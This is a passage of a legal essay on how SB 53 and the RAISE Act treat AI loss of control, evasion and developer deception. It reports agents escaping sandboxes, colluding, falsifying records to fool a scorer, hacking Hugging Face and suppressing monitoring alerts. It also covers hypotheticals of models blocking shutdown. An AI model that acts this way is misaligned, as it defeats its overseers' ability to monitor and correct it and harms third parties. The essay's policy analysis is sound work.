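A court could avoid these problems by requiring a model to evade everyone's control, but then a model that a developer secretly trained to work against its customers would not count, because the developer would still control it. Reading "or" as "either" would at least cover the customers' loss of control. It would probably be better to ask what control each person was entitled to expect, although the text does not directly require this.

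Anyone can download a model with published weights and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't stop, update or count the copies. The laws still apply to the developer, since they define deployment to include making a model available for modification and copying. But the developer deliberately gave up control of the downloaded copies by publishing the weights, so those copies have no developer control to evade.

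Only the person who runs the copy still has control over it, assuming that person counts as the "user". A copy that obeys a criminal who downloaded it has not evaded control unless it later escapes from the criminal. Someone who makes small changes to the model doesn't become its frontier developer, because they haven't used enough computing power to meet the definition. The clause would therefore still refer to the original developer, even though that company could do nothing about the copy.

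The evasion clause mentions only control by a model's developer or user, not limits set by others, such as a bank's firewall, a website's password or a court order. If an agent breaks into a bank because its user asked it to, it is still under its user's control, so the evasion clause would not cover the break-in. The autonomous-crime clause might, if nobody supervised it.

### The European test

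The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code is a set of commitments for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The definition appears in the safety chapter, which the Commission says is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

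The Code then lists several possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. These causes describe how control might be lost but are not part of the test itself. Neither state law has a similar list. Elsewhere, the Code includes evading human oversight and self-replication among many capabilities that could create risk. Its list of risk sources also includes the degree of autonomy that people give a model.

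The difference is clearest when nobody resists anything. In a hypothetical case, a power company starts by using a frontier model to forecast demand. A year later the model also sets the output of each power station, and operators approve its decisions. The operators almost never refuse, so the company drops the approvals. Eventually it closes the manual control room, and the people who knew how to balance the grid by hand retire. Then an engineer notices that the model handles heat waves badly. Nobody left at the company understands the system well enough to change it safely, and switching it off would black out the city because nobody can run the grid without it.

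The model has followed every instruction and would shut down on command, so it has not evaded control under the American clause, however broadly a court reads "evading". Under the European definition, people have lost the ability to modify the model reliably, and arguably the ability to shut it down. The off switch still works, but using it would cut off every hospital in the city, so the company's ability to shut the model down is hard to call reliable.

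If the model then mishandled a heat wave and 70 people died, the deaths would not come from any of the three kinds of conduct in the American definition. The model would not have helped with a weapon, committed anything like murder or evaded anyone's control. The developer might still have to report the deaths, because the separate "loss of control" incident category does not mention evasion. If a court gave "loss of control" its ordinary meaning, it could well apply the phrase to a power company that can no longer manage without its model.

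Apollo Research calls this kind of history a "human-led" path, in which people deliberately give a capable system more access and permissions. They may do so because they underestimate the risk or want short-term gains. On an "AI-led" path, the system exploits weaknesses to expand its own access. Apollo expects the two may happen together. The evasion clause covers only the AI-led path.

The two tests also come apart in other situations:

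| What happens | Has the model evaded control? | Have people lost the ability to direct, modify or shut it down? |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies itself to a server nobody can reach | Yes | Yes |
| It blocks a stop command until an engineer cuts the power | Probably | Only briefly |
| An agent leaves its sandbox but runs on its developer's servers | Probably | Not if someone notices in time |
| It hides an action from a monitor | Perhaps | Not necessarily |
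| A user strips out its safeguards | Probably not | The developer may have, but the user has not |
| Its developer publishes the weights | No | Nobody can shut down every copy |
| The power company comes to depend on it | No | Yes |

A strict reader of the European definition might find some loss of control in any of today's models, because nobody can "reliably" direct them in every respect. The Code limits this problem by covering only systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the European market. The definition is also hard to apply before an emergency. The power company, for example, may not find out that it can no longer run the grid until it tries.

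There are other definitions besides the European and American ones. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found that some writers define loss of control as losing reliable direction or oversight, while others require that people have no clear way to regain control. It drew 12 scenarios from those works and sorted them by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to stop. Its three categories are "deviation", which causes limited harm, "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. The American definition measures the harm but not the difficulty of stopping it, so a model that evades control for ten seconds counts the same as one that evades it permanently if they do the same damage.

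The shutdown disclosure that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 was closer to the European test, because it asked what people could still do.

The European test could still affect American law through the frameworks that companies write. Both state laws require a framework to cover how the developer incorporates international standards. A company that operates in Europe may prefer to write one document for all its regulators. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework from the evaluation group METR, repeats the Code's definition. If a large developer put this definition in the framework it published for California, it would have to comply with any commitments it attached to the definition. State law would then require it to give gradual dependence on AI more attention than the evasion clause alone does.

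### Oversight inside the company

Evasion matters most in practice in the framework rules on internal use, because a large developer has to plan for a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" before any disaster occurs. An oversight mechanism is more concrete than control. It could be a log, an approval step, a second model that reads the first one's output, or an engineer who reviews alerts. A developer can list its mechanisms, test whether a model gets around them, and decide what to do if it does.

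A company doesn't have to predict exactly how a model would get around its controls. Apollo Research considers methods for measuring dangerous capabilities too immature to rely on alone, and recommends also looking at where people use a system, which tools it has and what it is allowed to do with them. For example, a company that lets a model draft code but not install it on important servers reduces the risk, even if it hasn't determined whether the model would try to evade control.

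Recent evidence suggests that this risk is more than theoretical. The evidence California's legislators considered in 2025 came mostly from tests in which models deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

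Even that figure depends on what OpenAI counted, which the opening pages of the complaint do not explain. A company that counted every sandbox escape would report a much higher number than one that counted only agents it could not stop. One developer might report a higher number than another only because it counted more carefully.

What counts as "internal use" is also unclear. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions "development" and "use" separately, so a developer could argue that training or testing a model isn't using it. The argument isn't very strong, because developers clearly use models when they give them test tasks, and the framework has to address catastrophic risk from development anyway. But in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to fill part of this gap. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation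 for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems.

OpenAI said its own stronger safeguards had been costly and had delayed research. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could hold back smaller competitors by raising their costs, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. The same month, OpenAI said Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. The company paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger security, which is the kind of decision the framework rules are supposed to make companies plan for.

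### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public dispute over such a plan began in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

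OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In its safety report on the model, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only if a high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

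The Midas Project answered that one of OpenAI's earlier, less advanced models already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Encode's Nathan Calvin did not think the wording was ambiguous.

The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's framework, and nobody had to decide what the legislature meant by "evading the control". A developer that writes its own rules can also leave them vague and choose the reading that suits it when a model is ready for release. SB 53 limits this a little. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers false or misleading statements, but not a failure to comply with the framework. If a court decided that OpenAI's framework required the safeguards, the company's honest belief that it didn't would not clearly be a defense. If the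 explanation in the safety report in effect changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days.

No court is known to have considered these points. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no outcome appears to be public. The Midas Project made a second accusation in September 2026, after OpenAI released its Astra models. It said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for "loss of control", but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

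## How much harm the law requires

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to plan for disasters that have not happened and to report certain events that have. A large developer must carry out and summarize risk assessments, the subject of The Midas Project's second accusation, even if its models have never hurt anyone. Most incident reports are due only after someone has been killed or injured. The harm needed for a report ranges from none to more than 50 casualties, depending on the kind of event.

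SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses the forward-looking test. An employee in a covered job needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk endangers the public, even if nobody has been hurt yet. This test is easy to confuse with the definition of a critical safety incident, which requires harm in three of its four categories. San Francisco Public Press did so when it reported that the law protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe. When the paper asked Wiener whether the law protects people who speak up before harm occurs, he correctly answered "before or after".

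### Planning for disasters

A large developer must consider any foreseeable and material risk of an incident above the harm threshold, but neither law defines "material" numerically. Suppose engineers estimate that a model running a town's water supply has a one in 10,000 chance each year of defeating its shutdown controls and poisoning all 20,000 residents. One company might consider the risk immaterial because it is so unlikely, while another might multiply the two figures, get an average of two people poisoned a year, and consider it material. Either company could probably defend its choice if it followed the method in its published framework.

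The threshold of more than 50 people seems to count the dead and the seriously injured together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage are alternative thresholds that can't be combined, so an explosion that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million worth of buildings would meet neither.

Property losses are harder to measure than casualties. Stolen money and burned warehouses clearly count, but lost business may not. If a cyberattack grounded an airline for a week and cost it $1.2 billion in ticket sales, its planes would be undamaged and nobody would have taken its money. A state could argue that the expected sales were intangible property, though courts often distinguish lost profits from property damage. Copied trade secrets raise a similar problem, because the owner still has the files. The exclusion for share prices is clearer. If a model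 stole $300 million from a bank and the bank's market value fell by $2 billion on the news, only the $300 million would count.

### Incidents that require harm

If someone steals or alters a model's weights, the developer must report it only if death or bodily injury results. The injury does not have to be serious, so a broken wrist is enough. This category does not cover financial losses of any size, such as money a thief takes from bank accounts using the stolen model.

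The rule also delays the report. Suppose a company discovers in March that a gang has stolen its model's weights, and in October the gang uses the model to sabotage a factory, injuring a worker. The company doesn't have to report the theft in March. California's 15-day reporting period starts in October at the earliest, and only if the company hears about the sabotage and connects the injury to its model, which now runs on the gang's computers.

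The wording does not specify who takes the weights. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server without permission and the copy then injured someone, the developer would probably have to report that too.

Developers must also report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it is unclear whether that harm has to reach the full threshold. For example, a model with nobody supervising it might break into a chemical plant's computers and open a valve, releasing gas that could kill hundreds of people. If the wind blew the gas out to sea and only three workers went to the hospital, their injuries may not count as this kind of harm.

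A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. On a strict reading, it materializes only when a disaster of that size happens, so it has not materialized here. On a broader reading, the danger at the plant was a catastrophic risk that partly materialized, and the three injuries resulted from it.

The strict reading follows the definition more closely. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* assumes this reading and describes the reportable incidents as those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The broader reading better fits the purpose of reporting. Both legislatures wrote in their findings that prompt reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a report due only after the 51st casualty would mostly tell officials what they already knew from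 the news. The drafters also wrote only "harm" here, without repeating the threshold. A court could adopt either reading, but the definition is probably the stronger argument.

The choice between the strict and broader readings matters most when nobody is hurt. On the strict reading, a model that breaks out of its test environment and takes $10 million from a bank has caused no reportable harm. On the broader reading, its developer would have to assess whether the break-in had carried a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar loss.

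The remaining category that requires harm is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury to anyone. Neither AGORA's copy of SB 53 nor the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act defines "loss of control". If it means that people can no longer direct or stop a model, the hospital's model that sent 60 fatal doses was never out of control, because a pharmacist could have switched it off. Its developer might have no duty to report any of the deaths. If loss of control means any failure to do what people wanted, every harmful malfunction counts, including a warehouse robot running over someone's foot. A cautious company would report both incidents, since reports are exempt from public-records requests and a large developer that fails to report risks a $1 million fine.

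These rules produce odd results. A developer very probably has to file a report if its robot blocks a stop command and breaks one person's toe, but probably does not if its model steals $900 million without hurting anyone or deceiving the developer.

The emergency rule has a related gap. A developer that finds a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But an escape that involves no deception is not a critical safety incident until it hurts someone, so the rule, read literally, would not yet apply even if the model were about to open the gates of a dam. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

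### The deception clause

The deception clause does not require harm. It applies only when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Neither act defines "deceptive techniques". Forging a log entry is a clear example, and so is telling an engineer that a monitor is running after switching it off. Silence is harder to classify, because a model that finds a way out of its sandbox and doesn't mention it has arguably misled its developer only if the developer was relying on it to report such things. A model that exploits a software flaw to leave the sandbox in full view of its monitors does not deceive anyone. Using a stolen password falls somewhere in between, because a model that logs in as an engineer misrepresents its identity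 to the company's computers.

The clause applies only if the model also deceives its developer. If a bank uses an agent built on another company's model and the agent hides transfers from the bank's auditors, the clause does not apply, because the bank is only a user. The evasion clause would cover the bank's loss of control, but the developer would have to report it only if the harm was great enough. Lying to another AI model could count as deceiving the developer if the developer uses that model to monitor the first.

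The deception must be aimed at controls or monitoring, so the clause does not cover a model that falsely tells its developer it has finished a report. A model that fakes the results of a safety check comes closer to meeting the clause, especially if the company uses the check to decide what the model may do next.

Researchers sometimes test whether a model will cheat by giving it a fake monitor and a reason to do so. Without the exclusion for evaluations, these tests could produce reportable incidents, which would give companies a reason to run fewer of them. The exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but that was a test of hacking skill, which the exclusion does not obviously cover.

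A single test can also produce both the behavior it was designed to elicit and other behavior. Suppose a model fools the fake monitor, as the researchers expected, and then deletes the real logs of the experiment. The test wasn't designed to elicit the deletion, so the developer would have a weak argument for leaving it out of a report.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk will probably decide most cases. An agent that fakes a test result to finish a programming task on time has deceived its developer, but it is hard to connect that with 50 deaths. The connection is much easier to make if an agent falsifies records of who has accessed its weights.

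"Increased" also implies a baseline, which the laws do not specify. A company whose risk assessment already assumed that a model would deceive it could argue that one proven case shows little increase in risk, while a company that had described the same model as honest could not. The first company might therefore have less to report, although it would have had to disclose its assumption earlier.

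Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, told San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show in advance how much damage a safety problem would cause. She was criticizing the whistleblower rules, but developers could make a similar complaint about the deception clause. That clause is less demanding, though, because it requires evidence that the risk has risen, not a forecast of a particular disaster. The developer is still the first to judge whether the risk has risen, and usually nobody outside the company can check that judgment.

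### What counts as a single incident

The harm threshold applies to a "single incident", another term that neither act defines. A court could treat each event with its own time, place and victims as a separate incident, or it could group events that share a cause, such as one plan or one faulty software update, as one incident. Insurance lawyers have long argued about a similar question, because many policies limit how much the insurer pays for each "occurrence".

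| What happens | Total harm | Each event is a separate incident | A shared cause makes them one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model commit 10,000 thefts of $150,000 each | $1.5 billion | Below the threshold | Above it |
| A model causes 30 accidents with two deaths each | 60 deaths | Below the threshold | Above it |
| A model commits one theft of $900 million | $900 million | Below the threshold | Below it |

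The text gives some support to counting events separately. An incident report must include "the date" of the incident, which suits one event better than a months-long campaign, although a campaign also has a starting date. If any shared cause were enough to group events, the word "single" would have almost no effect, because everything that copies of one model do shares a cause in the model's training. A court that grouped events would therefore probably want a closer connection.

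The 10,000 thefts could have that connection. If one copy of the model planned them and the others carried them out on the same night, most people would call it a single incident, as they would if a gang robbed several branches of a bank in one operation. But if 10,000 customers each ran their own copy, and over a year each copy separately discovered the same way of stealing from its user's clients, the thefts would look like 10,000 incidents, even though the victims would lose the same $1.5 billion.

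In the hardest version, the copies do not cooperate but all start stealing within an hour of the same software update. A court could well group the thefts because the update is a shared cause and they happen close together in time. A developer assessing risk should probably assume that it would.

Suppose the 30 accidents involve driverless taxis run by a model that has learned to disconnect the receivers for stop commands. The model has evaded control, so the crashes involve one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. If all 30 happen on the morning after an update, the 60 deaths look like one incident above the threshold. If they happen in 30 cities over eight months, each incident has only two deaths.

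The developer would have to report the taxi crashes in both versions, because each crash is a loss of control that causes death. The state would receive 30 reports and could notice the pattern. No equivalent rule covers the thefts, since they injure nobody. The single-incident requirement therefore makes repeated financial losses much harder for the state to detect than repeated deaths.

The $900 million theft is a single incident on any reading, but it falls short of the $1 billion threshold. If the attack also corrupted the bank's records and the bank spent $150 million restoring them, a state could count that spending as damage to property, which would bring the total to $1.05 billion.

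Even without a report of the theft, a large developer would have to address the risk of a larger one in its next assessment. A model that can steal $900 million can very likely steal $1.1 billion from a larger bank, so the developer would struggle to claim that the larger theft was unforeseeable. It also could not publicly deny the risk without making a false or misleading statement.

### What the threshold leaves out

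Some large losses don't come from a single incident. Suppose thousands of landlords use the same model to manage deposits, and over several years it dishonestly keeps $400 from each of five million tenants. The tenants lose $2 billion, but no single incident comes close to the threshold. Similarly, if the power company gradually comes to depend on its model, there is no incident to measure against the threshold until something goes wrong and people are hurt.

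The threshold also leaves out most political harm. Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into a state's voter rolls and deletes 200,000 names. This is a cyberattack, and it may change who governs the state. But nobody has been injured, a voter's registration is not property in the ordinary sense, and restoring the database might cost a few million dollars. Officials could also lose practical control of a government without any attack, if they let models draft laws and decide benefits claims and then found they could no longer check the results.

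Safety laws often omit violations of rights, such as civil liberties. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and health care. They found that most reporting systems do not handle both safety incidents and rights incidents. One reason may be that people, rather than machines, were mainly responsible for violating rights in the past. Wei and Heim think more autonomous AI could change that. The EU's AI Act already includes both kinds of harm in its definition of a serious incident.

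The omission of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, matters most in practice because a developer and a state could still act on them. KQED describes two possible examples. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system and sent a message, as a researcher had challenged it to do. It then found a way to reach the wider internet, which was not part of the challenge. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

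Companies do not have to report escapes like these unless they also meet the conditions of the deception clause. KQED noted in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often they had happened at other companies.

The state might still learn about some near misses from the summaries that large developers send every three months. If an escape changed a company's assessment of the catastrophic risk from using a model internally, the summary might mention the escape. But the company decides what its assessment covers, and the summary could arrive months after the escape.

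A developer could also report a near miss voluntarily, although the laws give it little reason to. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports about models too small to count as frontier models, but has no similar provision for near misses involving frontier models. The public-records exemption might not cover a report about an event that is not a critical safety incident, so information a company volunteered could become public.

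### Would officials drown in reports?

Defenders of a high threshold worry that a lower one would produce more reports than officials could use. Encode's Sunny Gandhi made a similar argument about whistleblowers, telling San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, the number who might take unfair advantage of it would go "really high". Near misses are common in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events.

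Aviation has nevertheless collected near-miss reports for half a century. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system back to December 1, 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Similarly, an AI company that fixes the flaw behind an escape but tells no one leaves its competitors unaware of the danger.

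A reporting system can be useful even if most reports lead to no immediate action. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000. According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, combine reports about the same event, and choose which ones need a full analysis. In February 2026, the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard, or about one alert for every 250 reports.

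California would probably receive far fewer reports than NASA does. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 losses of control. Even if ten developers each reported that many every month, their 800 reports would be less than a tenth of what NASA received in February. Each report might take longer to understand than a pilot's account of a misheard clearance, since an agent can perform thousands of actions in a few hours. A badly written rule could also produce many more reports. For example, if developers had to report everything a model did without a user's request, they might have to include every unnecessary file an agent opened.

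The comparison with aviation is weaker on incentives. NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential and does not regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration does regulate them, but it waives penalties for people who report an inadvertent violation to NASA within 10 days, if the violation involved no crime or accident and they have had no other violation in the past five years. AI developers have no comparable promise. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to other state agencies, and New York's office is part of a financial regulator and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Wei and Heim warn that few systems succeed both in learning from mistakes and in punishing them, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report.

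Imitating the aviation system has not always worked. NASA also runs a voluntary reporting system for railroads, but Wei and Heim found that only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. A state that wanted near-miss reports from every developer might therefore have to require them and promise not to penalize companies for what they disclosed.

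Hospitals, airlines and medical-device manufacturers have similar duties to report mainly serious harm. But many of these industries also have voluntary channels for reporting less serious events, and the two AI laws do not create one for near misses. The defenders' argument is a better reason to keep minor events out of the mandatory system than to collect no information about them.

Data-breach laws offer some evidence that mandatory reporting can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by about 13%.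 Companies could similarly use several conditions in the deception clause, such as the exclusion for evaluations, to avoid reporting.

A more precise rule could avoid loopholes without producing too many reports. It might list specific events, such as an agent reaching a computer it had no permission to use or disabling a log, and let developers report the harmless ones in monthly batches. Developers could still have to report serious events immediately, even if the first report was incomplete. Wei and Heim suggest that companies could report severe incidents quickly and add details as they investigate, and both state laws already allow amended reports. A Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, including Wei, lists how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks.

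*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November that include expanding safety incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It mentions dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to require developers to report harmless escapes. New York may be able to act sooner, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements when it writes regulations.

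## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, tested against the text

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. SB 53 had been in force for six months. The agents did roughly what the autonomous-crime and evasion clauses describe, yet California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. New York's law had not taken effect, but its definitions are the same, so it would probably treat a similar attack the same way.

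### What the agents did

OpenAI used a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, KQED reported. Each agent worked in a sandbox whose only connection to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet.

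Two members of METR's staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later investigated why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The designers of ExploitGym had unintentionally included some impossible problems. Agents stuck on those problems looked for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

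Within hours the agents could produce correct answers without solving the problems. They still expected the automated scorer to read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI had apparently not set up this check. On July 11 they began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 agents eventually joined in. Early reports said they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and that agents took part despite recognizing that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

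OpenAI's monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test to the attack at the time, according to the company's 37-page account, as summarized in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it publicly took responsibility on July 21.

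The public knows this much because OpenAI let in three outside investigators on agreed terms. They spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They agreed not to examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They also write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

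### Applying the two clauses

The attack almost certainly counts as a cyberattack under the autonomous-crime clause. It would count even if a court required more than unauthorized access, because the agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers and then collected data. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

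The agents must also have acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. OpenAI could point out that its researchers chose the test, but choosing a task is not oversight, and nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. OpenAI could also cite its monitoring systems, but monitoring that alerts nobody until a week after the attack is hard to call meaningful. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which might show that oversight was possible but not that anyone was exercising it.

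The evasion clause probably applies too. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a court would not have to decide whose control counts. The agents crossed the boundary around each sandbox and the one that was supposed to keep them apart because these blocked what they were trying to do. That distinguishes the episode from a malfunction that happens to leave a model unsupervised. OpenAI's best counterargument is that it kept overall control, because the models ran on its own computers and it could presumably have stopped them at any time, but for more than a week it didn't know it needed to.

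The attack matched the conduct in both clauses, but the harm fell far short of the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. Nobody died or was injured. Encode's Nathan Calvin told KQED that the attack had "actually harmed a third party", but no public account puts Hugging Face's losses near $1 billion.

The attack still affects what OpenAI has to plan for, because after July the company could hardly claim that a larger attack was unforeseeable. Forlini mentions a bank or a hospital as a more serious target, and agents that can break into Hugging Face could plausibly break into either. If OpenAI's published framework promised safeguards for tests like this one, failing to provide them would also violate SB 53, even though nobody was hurt.

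### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out, or nearly so, because nobody was hurt and the losses were far below the threshold.

Only the category for a catastrophic risk that materializes is in doubt. If that category is read broadly, the state could ask whether the break-in carried a real risk of a billion-dollar loss. Many companies run models downloaded from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered those models could do a lot of damage elsewhere. But most of the agents seem to have been looking for information about a scorer, so sabotage on that scale looks less likely, although an accident can't be ruled out.

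This leaves the deception clause, which requires no harm. Much of the evidence on it appeared late. Wijk and colleagues published their findings about falsified records on August 26, after KQED's July article and state officials' August 10 answer.

The investigators found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the records evaluated, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the cases the investigators saw as tests that were easy to notice. Agents also changed some activity logs, but the records the investigators read came from a different source, which they did not see any agent successfully alter.

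Forging a record is clearly a deceptive technique, but it is less clear that the agents used it "against" OpenAI, as the clause requires. They were trying to fool a scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the most severe exceptions was an agent that proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description. If the people who would have reviewed that change did not work for OpenAI, even this agent was not deceiving its developer.

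The state could answer that the scorer and the records were both OpenAI's. A person who forges entries in a company's accounts to fool its auditing software has deceived the company, whether or not any employee reads them. This argument is good if the clause depends on the effect of the deception, but weaker if it depends on what the model was trying to do. The words "to subvert" suggest that purpose matters.

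The deception must also be aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring. A scorer measures performance, so it isn't obviously a control or a form of monitoring. Cheating on a test could weaken a model's safeguards if the company uses test scores to choose them. But here the cheating would have made the agents look better at hacking than they were, which would, if anything, have made OpenAI more careful. The falsified records are more serious, because a company that monitors its agents needs to know which commands they actually ran.

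### The exclusion for evaluations

KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The only exclusion that fits this description is in the deception clause, which exempts deception in the context of an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Lawyers could reasonably disagree about what "this behavior" means.

On the broad reading, it means getting around security by whatever methods work. OpenAI told its models to attempt advanced hacking and removed the filters that would have stopped them. Hackers commonly disguise their actions, so a company that tests hacking should expect some deception. The word "context" also helps OpenAI, because it could cover everything an agent does during a test, including behavior the test was not meant to measure. Companies might also run fewer tests if they had to report every unexpected result.

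On the narrow reading, "this behavior" refers to what the clause has just described, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. It was not designed to test whether agents would falsify their own records, and OpenAI has said the agents' behavior was unintended. Much of that behavior also took place on another company's servers, which were not part of the test.

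The narrow reading is better. It follows the grammar of the sentence and fits the exclusion's likely purpose, which is to avoid requiring a report every time researchers deliberately provoke deception. When a test reveals something it wasn't meant to test, the company has learned something new about its model, and an official would have more reason to want a report. The broad reading would also exempt many of the most serious incidents, since developers test their most capable models before releasing them.

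OpenAI could accept the narrow reading and still deny that it had to report, because the deception must have occurred in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot". But it was a warning mostly because it showed that the agents could cooperate and break into another company. The falsified records were small experiments, and taken alone they show a much smaller increase in risk. A state lawyer would want to treat the cheating, the falsified records and the attack as one course of conduct, since the agents seem to connect them in their own messages.

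The case for a duty to report is therefore reasonable but far from certain. Although the evaluation exclusion received the most attention, OpenAI would probably do better to argue that its agents were trying to fool a scorer and that their deception added little to the danger.

A later disclosure may fit the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The exclusion would not apply to agents doing ordinary work inside a company, because they are not in an evaluation. Suppressing an alert also interferes directly with monitoring. The state would still have to show that the agents used these abilities and that their methods were deceptive.

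### The state's answer

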